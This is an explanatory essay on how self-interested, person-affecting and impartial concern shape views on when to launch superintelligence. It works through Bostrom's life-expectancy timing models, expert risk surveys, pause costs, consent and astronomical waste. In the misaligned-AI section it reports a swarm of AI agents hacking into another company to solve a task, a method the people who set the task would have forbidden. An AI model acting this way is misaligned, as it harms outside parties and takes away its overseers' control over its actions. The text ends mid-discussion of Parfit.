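# Personal survival and AI existential risk: how identity, copies and simulations affect self-interested and impartial concern

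## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their own researchers believe that it could kill everyone. It might also cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Should a given person want these companies to launch it now, later or never? The answer depends on how dangerous a launch would be and on whose lives the person counts. What a person has to fear from AI might also depend on theories philosophers have raised about what makes someone the same person over time, about quantum physics and infinite universes, and about whether human beings live inside a computer simulation.

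In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares deciding whether and when to develop superintelligence to a heart patient's decision about a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but refusing it is also dangerous. Going without superintelligence is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day in a world without it.

### Three kinds of concern

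Three people may agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates. The first has self-interested concern, which is concern only for how one's own life goes, including how long it lasts. This person weighs the chance that a launch kills them against the chance that something else kills them before a later, safer launch. A man of eighty with heart failure may well prefer to launch now, because he has few years to lose and will probably not live to see a later date. A healthy woman of twenty has time to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom adds that poverty and misery, like age and illness, favor an earlier launch, since a person with a bad life has less to lose and more to gain. Never launching suits a self-interested person mainly when the danger is extreme and research barely reduces it.

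The second person cares about everyone now alive. This is a simple form of the person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, human extinction is as bad as the deaths of about eight billion people, and the loss of the generations who would never be born does not make it worse. This person has to weigh the interests of the old and sick, who cannot wait, against those of the young and healthy, who can. Bostrom takes this standpoint in his models of timing and often finds that it is best to move quickly, with a short pause just before the launch.

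The third person has impartial concern, which gives equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of people who may exist in the future. (Bostrom calls this standpoint "impersonal".) Extinction now would also mean the loss of every later generation, so a long delay that makes a launch slightly safer can be worth the lives lost in the meantime. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could in theory be best. The third person's answer is therefore likely to be "later". "Never" is less likely, because a successful launch might benefit future people too. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

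Self-interested and impartial concern can justify accepting different levels of risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. Most people have a mix of both concerns. Bostrom notes that an old man who loves his grandchild may want a later launch of superintelligence than would be best for himself alone. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warns that he left the impersonal analysis for another time, and that choosing the best date all things considered would require taking other important factors into account.

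### Misaligned AI, existential risk and catastrophe probability

Misaligned AI is a highly capable AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes two broad routes to disaster, in which people may turn powerful AI into a weapon or may lose control of it. Misalignment belongs to the second. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a small example of unwanted behaviour. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The agents chose this method themselves, and the people who had set the task would have forbidden it.

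An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The definition covers several different outcomes. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four:

- extinction, in which no human life remains
- near-extinction, in which the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny
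- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives

They count the first three as failures to survive and leave out the fourth. The differences matter more to some people than to others. A self-interested person might live long and comfortably under the political control of AI systems, while an impartial person might see the same outcome as the loss of nearly everything valuable in the future. Conversely, a disaster that killed one person in ten would put everyone alive in grave personal danger, yet humanity might recover completely.

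The catastrophe probability is the probability that launching superintelligent AI kills everyone. People often call it P(doom), but according to Axios, some use that name to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

A second ambiguity is whether an estimate of doom is an overall probability or is conditional on extremely powerful AI being built. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine an argument with the premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Suppose a researcher gives the first premise a probability of 50% and thinks that extremely powerful AI, once it exists, has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. Her overall estimate of doom is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. But a person deciding whether to want a launch needs the 20% figure, because it is the risk if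 the launch goes ahead. Overall estimates therefore tend to understate the danger of a launch to the extent that the people who give them doubt that anyone will build such systems.

### Current estimates

The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. Their median estimate was 10%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 18.3%. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and another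 quarter at 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%.

These figures do not measure the catastrophe probability as defined above. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question from the 2023 round, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent could answer 10% while expecting nearly everyone to stay alive. The median in 2023 was 5%, half the later figure. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question. The mean answer was 50.5%, though people who attend such an event are hardly a random sample. AI Impacts' own sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that supplied the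 names.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a more exact question in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate for the period up to 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A consistent forecaster can't consider the sudden death of everyone more likely than the sudden death of a tenth, so the panel appears less worried about extinction than one might infer from the headline figure of 10%.

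Individual estimates differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun. The list draws on secondary sources, including Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, and the people on it did not all answer the same question. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a clearer estimate in September 2026, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10%. The Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view and that he rated the risk from present models as low.

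The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to estimate it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, puts the chance at 10–20% but told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess. There is no record of past launches from which to calculate a frequency. A conclusion about what a person should want is therefore more secure if it holds at both 1% and 25% than if it depends on a figure near 10%.

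### Expected value

A decision depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities. The usual way to combine the two is to calculate an expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a woman has 10 years left to live without superintelligence. Launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise gives her another 100 years. If she values only years of life, the expected value of the launch for her is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100, or 80 years. Waiting 20 years would halve the risk to 10%, but she would die before then, so waiting leaves her with only her 10 years.

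For someone who counts everyone alive today, the two options are close. Launching now would leave an expected 6.4 billion of about 8 billion people alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year wait, and launching then would leave an expected 90% of the remaining 6.8 billion alive, or 6.1 billion. A small change in the assumptions would reverse the order. Now suppose that a successful launch leads to a trillion future lives. For someone who counts those lives, launching now has an expected value of 800 billion lives and waiting has one of 900 billion. The difference of 100 billion is many times the number of people alive today. The risks and the future population are invented, but the same facts give one person a clear reason to hurry and another a clear reason to wait.

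Two options can offer the same expected years of life but differ in expected value. A coin toss that doubles a person's remaining 40 years of life on heads and kills them on tails leaves their expected number of years at 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept the bet, even with an extra year of life added to the prize. They may value distant years less than near ones, or dislike the risk itself. A calculation of what a person has reason to want has to allow for such preferences.

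### Strong reasons and rational priority

Avoiding misaligned AI is a "rational priority" for someone only if their reason to do so outweighs their reasons to attend to other things. People often confuse this with having a strong reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, which other reasons may still outweigh.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* shows how easily impartial and self-interested concern can be confused. Its signatories call for preventing human extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. This is a claim about what the world should work on, and it doesn't rank AI above the other dangers. A woman who has just found a lump in her breast can agree with the statement and still have a stronger reason to see a doctor than to work on AI risk.

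Priority also depends on what a person can change. Most people can do more about their blood pressure than about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a self-interested person might regard AI as a very serious threat to their life and still spend their effort elsewhere. An impartial person multiplies the same tiny change they could make to that probability by a much larger number of lives.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Such comparisons between AI and other global disasters leave out heart disease, cancer and the other ordinary causes of death that each person also faces.

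### Mundane and arcane considerations

Bostrom divides considerations about the timing of superintelligence into two classes. Mundane considerations, such as death rates and the quality of life before and after a launch, are ones most educated people today would understand and not find outlandish. Arcane considerations are all the others, including simulation theory, anthropics (reasoning from one's own existence as an observer) and infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes when the value at stake is infinite).

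*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only mundane considerations, and only for people who already exist. Bostrom thinks the arcane ones are relevant and important but harder to understand, and he did not want them to obscure simpler points. He notes in a footnote that if they are included, a person's expected remaining lifespan may be infinite with or without superintelligence. If so, comparing expected years no longer favours either choice.

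Depending on the theory of personal identity, the person who enjoys the centuries after a successful launch may or may not be, in the sense that matters, the same person who hoped for them. Copying might mean that the death of one body does not end a life, if an exact duplicate carries on with the same memories and intentions. Branching might leave some version of a person alive after any catastrophe, because on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in its own branch. Simulation might change both the danger and what there is to lose, since people in a simulated world could die because someone switched it off, and might have no long human future to protect.

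## Life-expectancy models: what AI risk means for one person's survival

A life-expectancy model compares how long a person can expect to live if superintelligence arrives now, later or never. The first of Bostrom's models allows only an immediate launch or none at all, and the later ones add safety research, impatience, dislike of risk, a pause just before the launch, and safety tests. In all of them, a launch either succeeds or kills everyone at once, and one average person represents everybody alive today. Self-interested concern and the simple person-affecting view lead to the same launch date for that person, but to different dates for people who are much older, younger or sicker than average.

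### Launching now or never

Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years, and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch of superintelligence, new medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this figure cautious because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

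If x is the catastrophe probability, launching now gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, against 40 for never launching. The launch raises life expectancy when

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Here m0 is the mortality hazard before the launch and m1 is the hazard after a successful one. At a constant hazard m, a person lives another 1/m years on average, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes m0 1/40 (2.5% a year) and one of 1,400 years makes m1 1/1,400. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch, and both must be positive. If a year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the limit rises to 98.6%.

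Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were twice as good. The limit also depends on access to the new treatments, which Bostrom leaves out of his calculations. If a person has a one in ten chance of receiving them and otherwise lives the usual 40 years, success is worth 176 years on average, and the limit falls to 77%. Bostrom's claim that the poor have the most to gain from an early launch assumes that the benefits would reach them.

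The limit applies to the chance that a launch kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance of misaligned AI. Bostrom notes that misaligned AI might leave many people alive, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100% on his assumptions. But survival under misaligned AI might be worse than death. One reader of Bostrom's paper objects that the model leaves out the possibility that narrowly failing to align AI could put large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If a launch carries even a 5% risk of 1,400 years that are each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the lowest acceptable chance of success rises from about 3% to 8%.

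A person who would accept a launch at high risk still has a strong reason to want the risk lower. Cutting the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy if success brings 1,400 years of life, but only about five months if it brings the ordinary 40. The prospect of a very long life therefore makes avoiding misaligned AI more valuable to a self-interested person, but it also makes a dangerous launch more tempting. An individual who lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in a million would gain only about 12 hours of expected life, even if success brought 1,400 years.

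### Waiting for a safer launch

If researchers can make a launch safer, a person also has to decide how long to let them work. Bostrom assumes that the catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). If the launch comes after t years, the average person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−r t)) × 1/m1.

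The first term counts the years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow success. E(t) is greatest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), or immediately if it is already lower. When safety improves by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with the initial catastrophe probability across the top.

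| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table repeats 14.3 years in the cell for 95% risk and 1% progress. A reader who recoded Bostrom's model found the slip, and the formula gives 31.4.)

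In the model, a fairly early launch is best if safety research progresses very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, or very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. The longest delays come between these extremes, when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research makes no progress, launching is still better than never launching at a 95% risk, which is below the 97% limit, but not at 99%.

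If the risk from AI is 10%, the median estimate AI researchers gave, and safety improves by 10% a year, an immediate launch is best for the average person. If the risk is 25%, the formula gives a wait of just under three years.

Several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it more or less was, since he had chosen it as an illustration. The figure has little effect on the best launch date. If success brought unlimited life, the threshold for launching at 10% yearly progress would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Once the years after a launch greatly outnumber the years before it, the best date depends on the chance of reaching them, and so on the mortality hazard and the pace of safety research.

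### Impatience, better lives and dislike of risk

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. The 1,400 years after a launch then count as 33, and the 40 years without one as 18. If there is no hope of further safety progress, launching is now worthwhile only when the risk is below about 44%, less than half the original limit. Discounting also lengthens the best delay. At an initial risk of 20% and yearly safety progress of 10%, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

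Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch is also much better, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. With an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if quality of life stays the same. If later life is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

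If the risk of dying from an AI launch falls by 10% a year and future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, even an infinitely good life afterwards would justify launching immediately only if the current risk were below about 34%. Above that, a short wait improves the chance of surviving the launch by enough to outweigh both the chance of dying beforehand and the discount on later benefits.

To allow for people who would refuse to bet their life on a coin toss, Bostrom uses a utility function, a formula that converts years of life into their value for the person:

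u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

In this formula, x is the number of years (after discounting and adjustment for quality), and γ measures how quickly additional years lose value. He takes a middle value of 0.26 for γ from studies in health economics. At that value, doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning before taking the bet. A life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so the limit in the now-or-never choice without discounting falls from 97% to 93%.

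Bostrom combines this risk aversion with the 3% discount rate and the assumption that life is twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6%. He concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. However, the values of γ come from research on lives of ordinary length, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value living for centuries.

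The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise total welfare and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value, because people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer but would lose everything by dying. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner can accept a much greater total risk, because people then stand to gain longer lives as well as more consumption. This supports Bostrom's result that the case for taking a large risk depends far more on the hope of living longer than on the hope of greater wealth.

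### A pause once the system exists

The simple timing model assumes that a company could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models separate the time until the system exists from any further delay before its release. He assumes that safety improves fastest once the system exists, because researchers can learn more when they have it to study. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the following year, 5% or 10% a year for another five years, and 2% a year after that.

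On these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk almost in half. If the system were ready today with a risk of 20%, or 50% in the scenario with slower later progress, the best pause would be 1.3 years. At 80% it would be 6.3 years. These figures recur throughout his results because he assumes that research slows down at those points. Different guesses about the pace of research would give different pauses.

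The same assumptions can favour hurrying to build the system. In one scenario it would normally be ready in ten years, and until then safety improves by only 5% a year. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 8.7 years before it would normally have been ready. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy assumes that people who rushed to build the system would then be able and willing to stop.

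The best pause also depends on the death rate. Suppose medicine without superintelligence cut mortality to one death per 1,400 people a year. In the scenario where the system is ready today at 50% risk and later progress is slow, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a discount rate of 1.5%. Higher mortality would shorten some pauses. If it doubled while people waited, the best pause at 80% risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6.

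Safety tests allow the launch date to depend on what researchers find. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows the risk when the system is ready, and seven values from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment, so the tests identify very risky systems fairly well but do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

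Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay before launch. If later progress is slow, testing raises the average delay from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is faster, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises by about 3% or more in both cases. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

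He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced very suddenly once it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. One reader replied that many of these describe failed pauses, and that a successful one would stop progress in chips and algorithms too. Bostrom prefers that a leading company use up its lead over its rivals on additional safety work, since such a pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. By his account, though, current leads are only a few months.

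Under the models, a fixed group of people should not wait forever. Another reader suspected otherwise, because each new calculation would give the same delay as the last, but after a year of research the risk is lower and the remaining wait is a year shorter. However, new people are born during the wait, and they are young enough to prefer a further delay. Bostrom acknowledges the danger in a footnote, noting that if the people who control the launch are always healthy and not very old, each new set of them may have its own reasons to put it off.

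### The young and the old

For one person, the trade-off comes down to a simple rule. The following example is not Bostrom's. It considers only the chance of living to see a successful launch, and ignores discounting and the years before the launch. Let p be the catastrophe probability, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m the person's mortality hazard. Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch in the proportion r × p/(1 − p) a year, and it lowers the chance of being alive for the launch in the proportion m. Waiting therefore pays as long as

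r × p/(1 − p) > m,

and it stops paying when p has fallen to m/(m + r).

Suppose research reduces the risk from AI at a rate of 10% a year. A healthy young adult with a hazard of 0.1% should want to wait until the risk is about 1%. For someone with Bostrom's average hazard of 2.5%, the stopping point is 20%, close to the 18.6% from his full formula. For a person of about eighty, with a hazard of 5%, it is 33%.

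If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 39 years to fall to 1%, and the young adult's hazard rises as she ages. If her hazard doubles every eight years, roughly as death rates do during adult life, her best launch date is about 21 years away, when the risk is 6%. The old man's best date is four years away, even if his hazard stays at 5%. The table shows each person's chance of living to see a successful launch.

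| Launch date | Young woman | Man of eighty |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| In 4 years | 66% | 54% |
| In 21 years | 88% | 33% |

Each of them would lose more than 20 percentage points by accepting the other's date. Nobody can compensate the man for waiting, because he will probably be dead before the benefits arrive. Two people of the same age and health do not have this conflict, because the same launch saves or kills them both. Someone who mainly wants to keep themselves and those close to them alive would want superintelligence at the last moment that still saves them, and would consider both too much caution and too much haste dangerous.

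That doesn't mean such a person should try to speed up AI. At a catastrophe probability of 10%, launching a year earlier raises the young woman's chance of survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point gives her over ten times as much. For the man of eighty, however, launching a year earlier improves his chance of survival more than lowering that probability by four points.

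Cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, might reduce the conflict. If it had a 50% chance of working, a death before the launch would be only half as bad, so a hazard of 2.5% would initially count as 1.25%, and the stopping point would fall from 20% to 11%. Bostrom agrees with readers who suggested that progress in cryonics or ordinary longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thinks current preservation methods have a reasonable chance of working, but hardly anyone signs up for them.

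A society might also give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would then count for more. But if about seventy years makes a full life, the young would have the stronger claim, since an early launch might deprive them of the rest of those years. Bostrom rejects this view, which he thinks confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

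### What a short pause costs in lives

The basic model in the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses a constant hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The model's death rate is therefore more than three times the current one. Forty years may be a fair estimate of the average person's remaining life, but most people's risk of death is very small for decades and large near the end, rather than constant.

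The error matters most for short pauses, because the harm they do depends on how many people die during them. At an initial risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of eight months. With a death rate of 0.76%, it gives about 11 years, which is too long because people alive today would age during the wait and die at a rising rate. The best launch date for them lies between the two, and the case for launching almost immediately at that level of risk depends on an unrealistic death rate.

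In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two. Whether a pause of that length is good for existing people depends on how much it reduces the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year pause must lower it by at least 0.7 percentage points to benefit the world's population on balance. A two-year pause must lower it by 1.4 points. With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%, a one-year pause must lower it by 2.3 points. The threshold is only 0.09 points for the young woman in the example above and 4.7 points for the man of eighty.

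Suppose a one-year pause lowers the risk from 10% to 9%. About 62 million people would die during the pause, though on average a tenth of them would have died in a catastrophe anyway. The lower risk would save an expected 81 million. The pause is therefore worthwhile at actual death rates, but a mistake at the rates Bostrom uses. A pause after the system exists could be even better. If the risk really fell at 70% a year at first, four months of work would lower it from 10% to 7%, and even the eighty-year-old man would benefit from waiting.

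### A chance of extinction and the certainty of mass death

In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader based an objection on this. The now-or-never model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as certain death for 97% of humanity and long lives for the rest. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of the world for the sake of the other 3%. But the gamble on extinction looks even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild and have children.

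Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch at a risk below 97% raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Certain death for some and long life for others would also be very unequal, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

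The reader answered that the later models have the same feature at lower risk. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and safety progress is 5% a year, launching is best in the basic timing model when the risk is still 32%, because life expectancy would then be 774 years.

For a purely self-interested person, the two cases are alike if the victims are chosen at random, because she has a 97% chance of dying in each and doesn't consider what happens to everyone else. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Bostrom's claim about individual life expectancy. It does count against using that claim to decide for humanity, because a model of this kind cannot distinguish human extinction from a disaster that some people survive.

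### Children, strangers and the survival of the world

Jan Kulveit, in a comment on Bostrom's paper, objected that counting years of healthy life misses that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes while giving no weight to people who would never be born. If a living woman wants humanity to continue after her death, its extinction would frustrate her wish.

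Bostrom had argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandchildren who love their grandparents may want an earlier launch for the grandparents' sake. He conceded that a wish for the world to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he might never write. He said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. It may be "a component in a more plausible complex view", and he thinks it useful to work out what each component implies before combining them.

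The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table tested how the results would change if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. At an initial risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, a purely selfish person would do best to delay the launch by eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. A person willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. The longer wait would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 6%, a third of what it would be at the selfish date.

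In every case the reader took from Bostrom's table, this sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years. If people gave up half their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years. The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice regardless of what the delay achieves. When research makes no progress, for example, the extra delay achieves nothing. Still, the method shows that the case for an early launch is weak if people have even modest concern for anyone beyond the present generation. How much weight future people should have is a question for impartial calculations.

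### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent, although the launch would be the most momentous act in human history. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, but he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people want what the models assume. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

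Haggstrom is 58 and counts his own prospects of reaching 65 among the things at stake. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a position he can retreat from, because the paper reads as an argument for speed but a critic who attacks it will be told that it only explores one point of view. In reply to a similar charge on the forum, Bostrom said it was plausible that people would quote the paper in this way. He also defended the comparison with surgery, where the patient makes the final decision and an analysis of the risks can help inform it. Similarly, he argued, one can study what a launch would mean for different people without settling who should have the power to choose.

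Unlike surgery, which a single patient can refuse, a launch affects everyone, including people with opposite interests, and a calculation for the average person is no substitute for their consent. If everyone in the world voted to maximise their own chance of survival, the majority would probably choose to wait longer than Bostrom's average person would, because the median person alive is a little over 30 and faces a yearly risk of death far below 2.5%.

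## Impartial calculations: what future people and AI successors add

People who might be born after a launch have no vote on it, and the life-expectancy models leave them out. An impartial calculation includes them, and there may be enough of them that their interests outweigh those of everyone alive today.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asks what humanity loses by delaying space colonisation. Stars are shining on empty space now, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with worthwhile lives. If colonisation comes later, some of those people will never live.

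He estimates the loss from three numbers. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might build computers around each star that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs about 10^17 a second, or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom also gives a much lower estimate for readers who doubt that computers could support people. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make 10^23 people, and a second's delay would then cost more than ten trillion lives.

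Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly important. A civilisation that dies out before it colonises space never will. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

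He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to check. Suppose that a successful launch leads to a future of T years, all equally valuable, and that the risk of catastrophe is p. Launching now has an expected value of (1 − p) × T. Waiting d years to reduce the risk by Δ has an expected value of (1 − p + Δ) × (T − d). The two are equal when

d = T × Δ/(1 − p + Δ).

If the future lasts a billion years, cutting existential risk from 1% to zero is worth 10 million years of delay. Cutting it from 20% to 19% is worth about 12 million. These figures depend on how long the future lasts. The size of the future population doesn't affect them, because it multiplies the benefit of lower risk and the loss from delay equally.

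Bostrom's argument applies to any view that gives every life equal weight, regardless of when it is lived or how many others there are. He says it also holds if the future is discounted, but only at a tiny rate. At 3% a year, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would justify a delay of only about five months. He sets aside the possibility of infinitely many people, which raises separate problems.

### What living people could gain from the far future

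*Astronomical Waste* also considers utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to see space colonised, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. For the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote, that was 240 billion years. He compares this loss with those from poverty, hunger and disease, and concludes that existential risk would be a very important but not completely dominating concern for these utilitarians.

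But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people now alive will share in the colonisation of space. Medicine might halt ageing in their lifetimes, and they might then enjoy billions of years of subjective experience. Even a 1% chance of such a life could have enormous expected value, unless extra years and resources soon stop making a life better.

People alive today must themselves survive to benefit from humanity's future. Bostrom therefore says that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance speed against safety, while a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare, should always choose safety when the two conflict.

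### Why some views give possible people no weight

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a case that resembles a successful launch. Everyone can live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone accepts, and human history ends when they die. Some people see nothing wrong with this, because they believe that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and a person who is never born can't be worse off.

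Parfit thinks the principle is deeply mistaken. In one of his examples, Clare can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Conceiving now is not worse for the first child, whose life will be worth living and who would otherwise never exist. Yet most people believe Clare should wait. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem.

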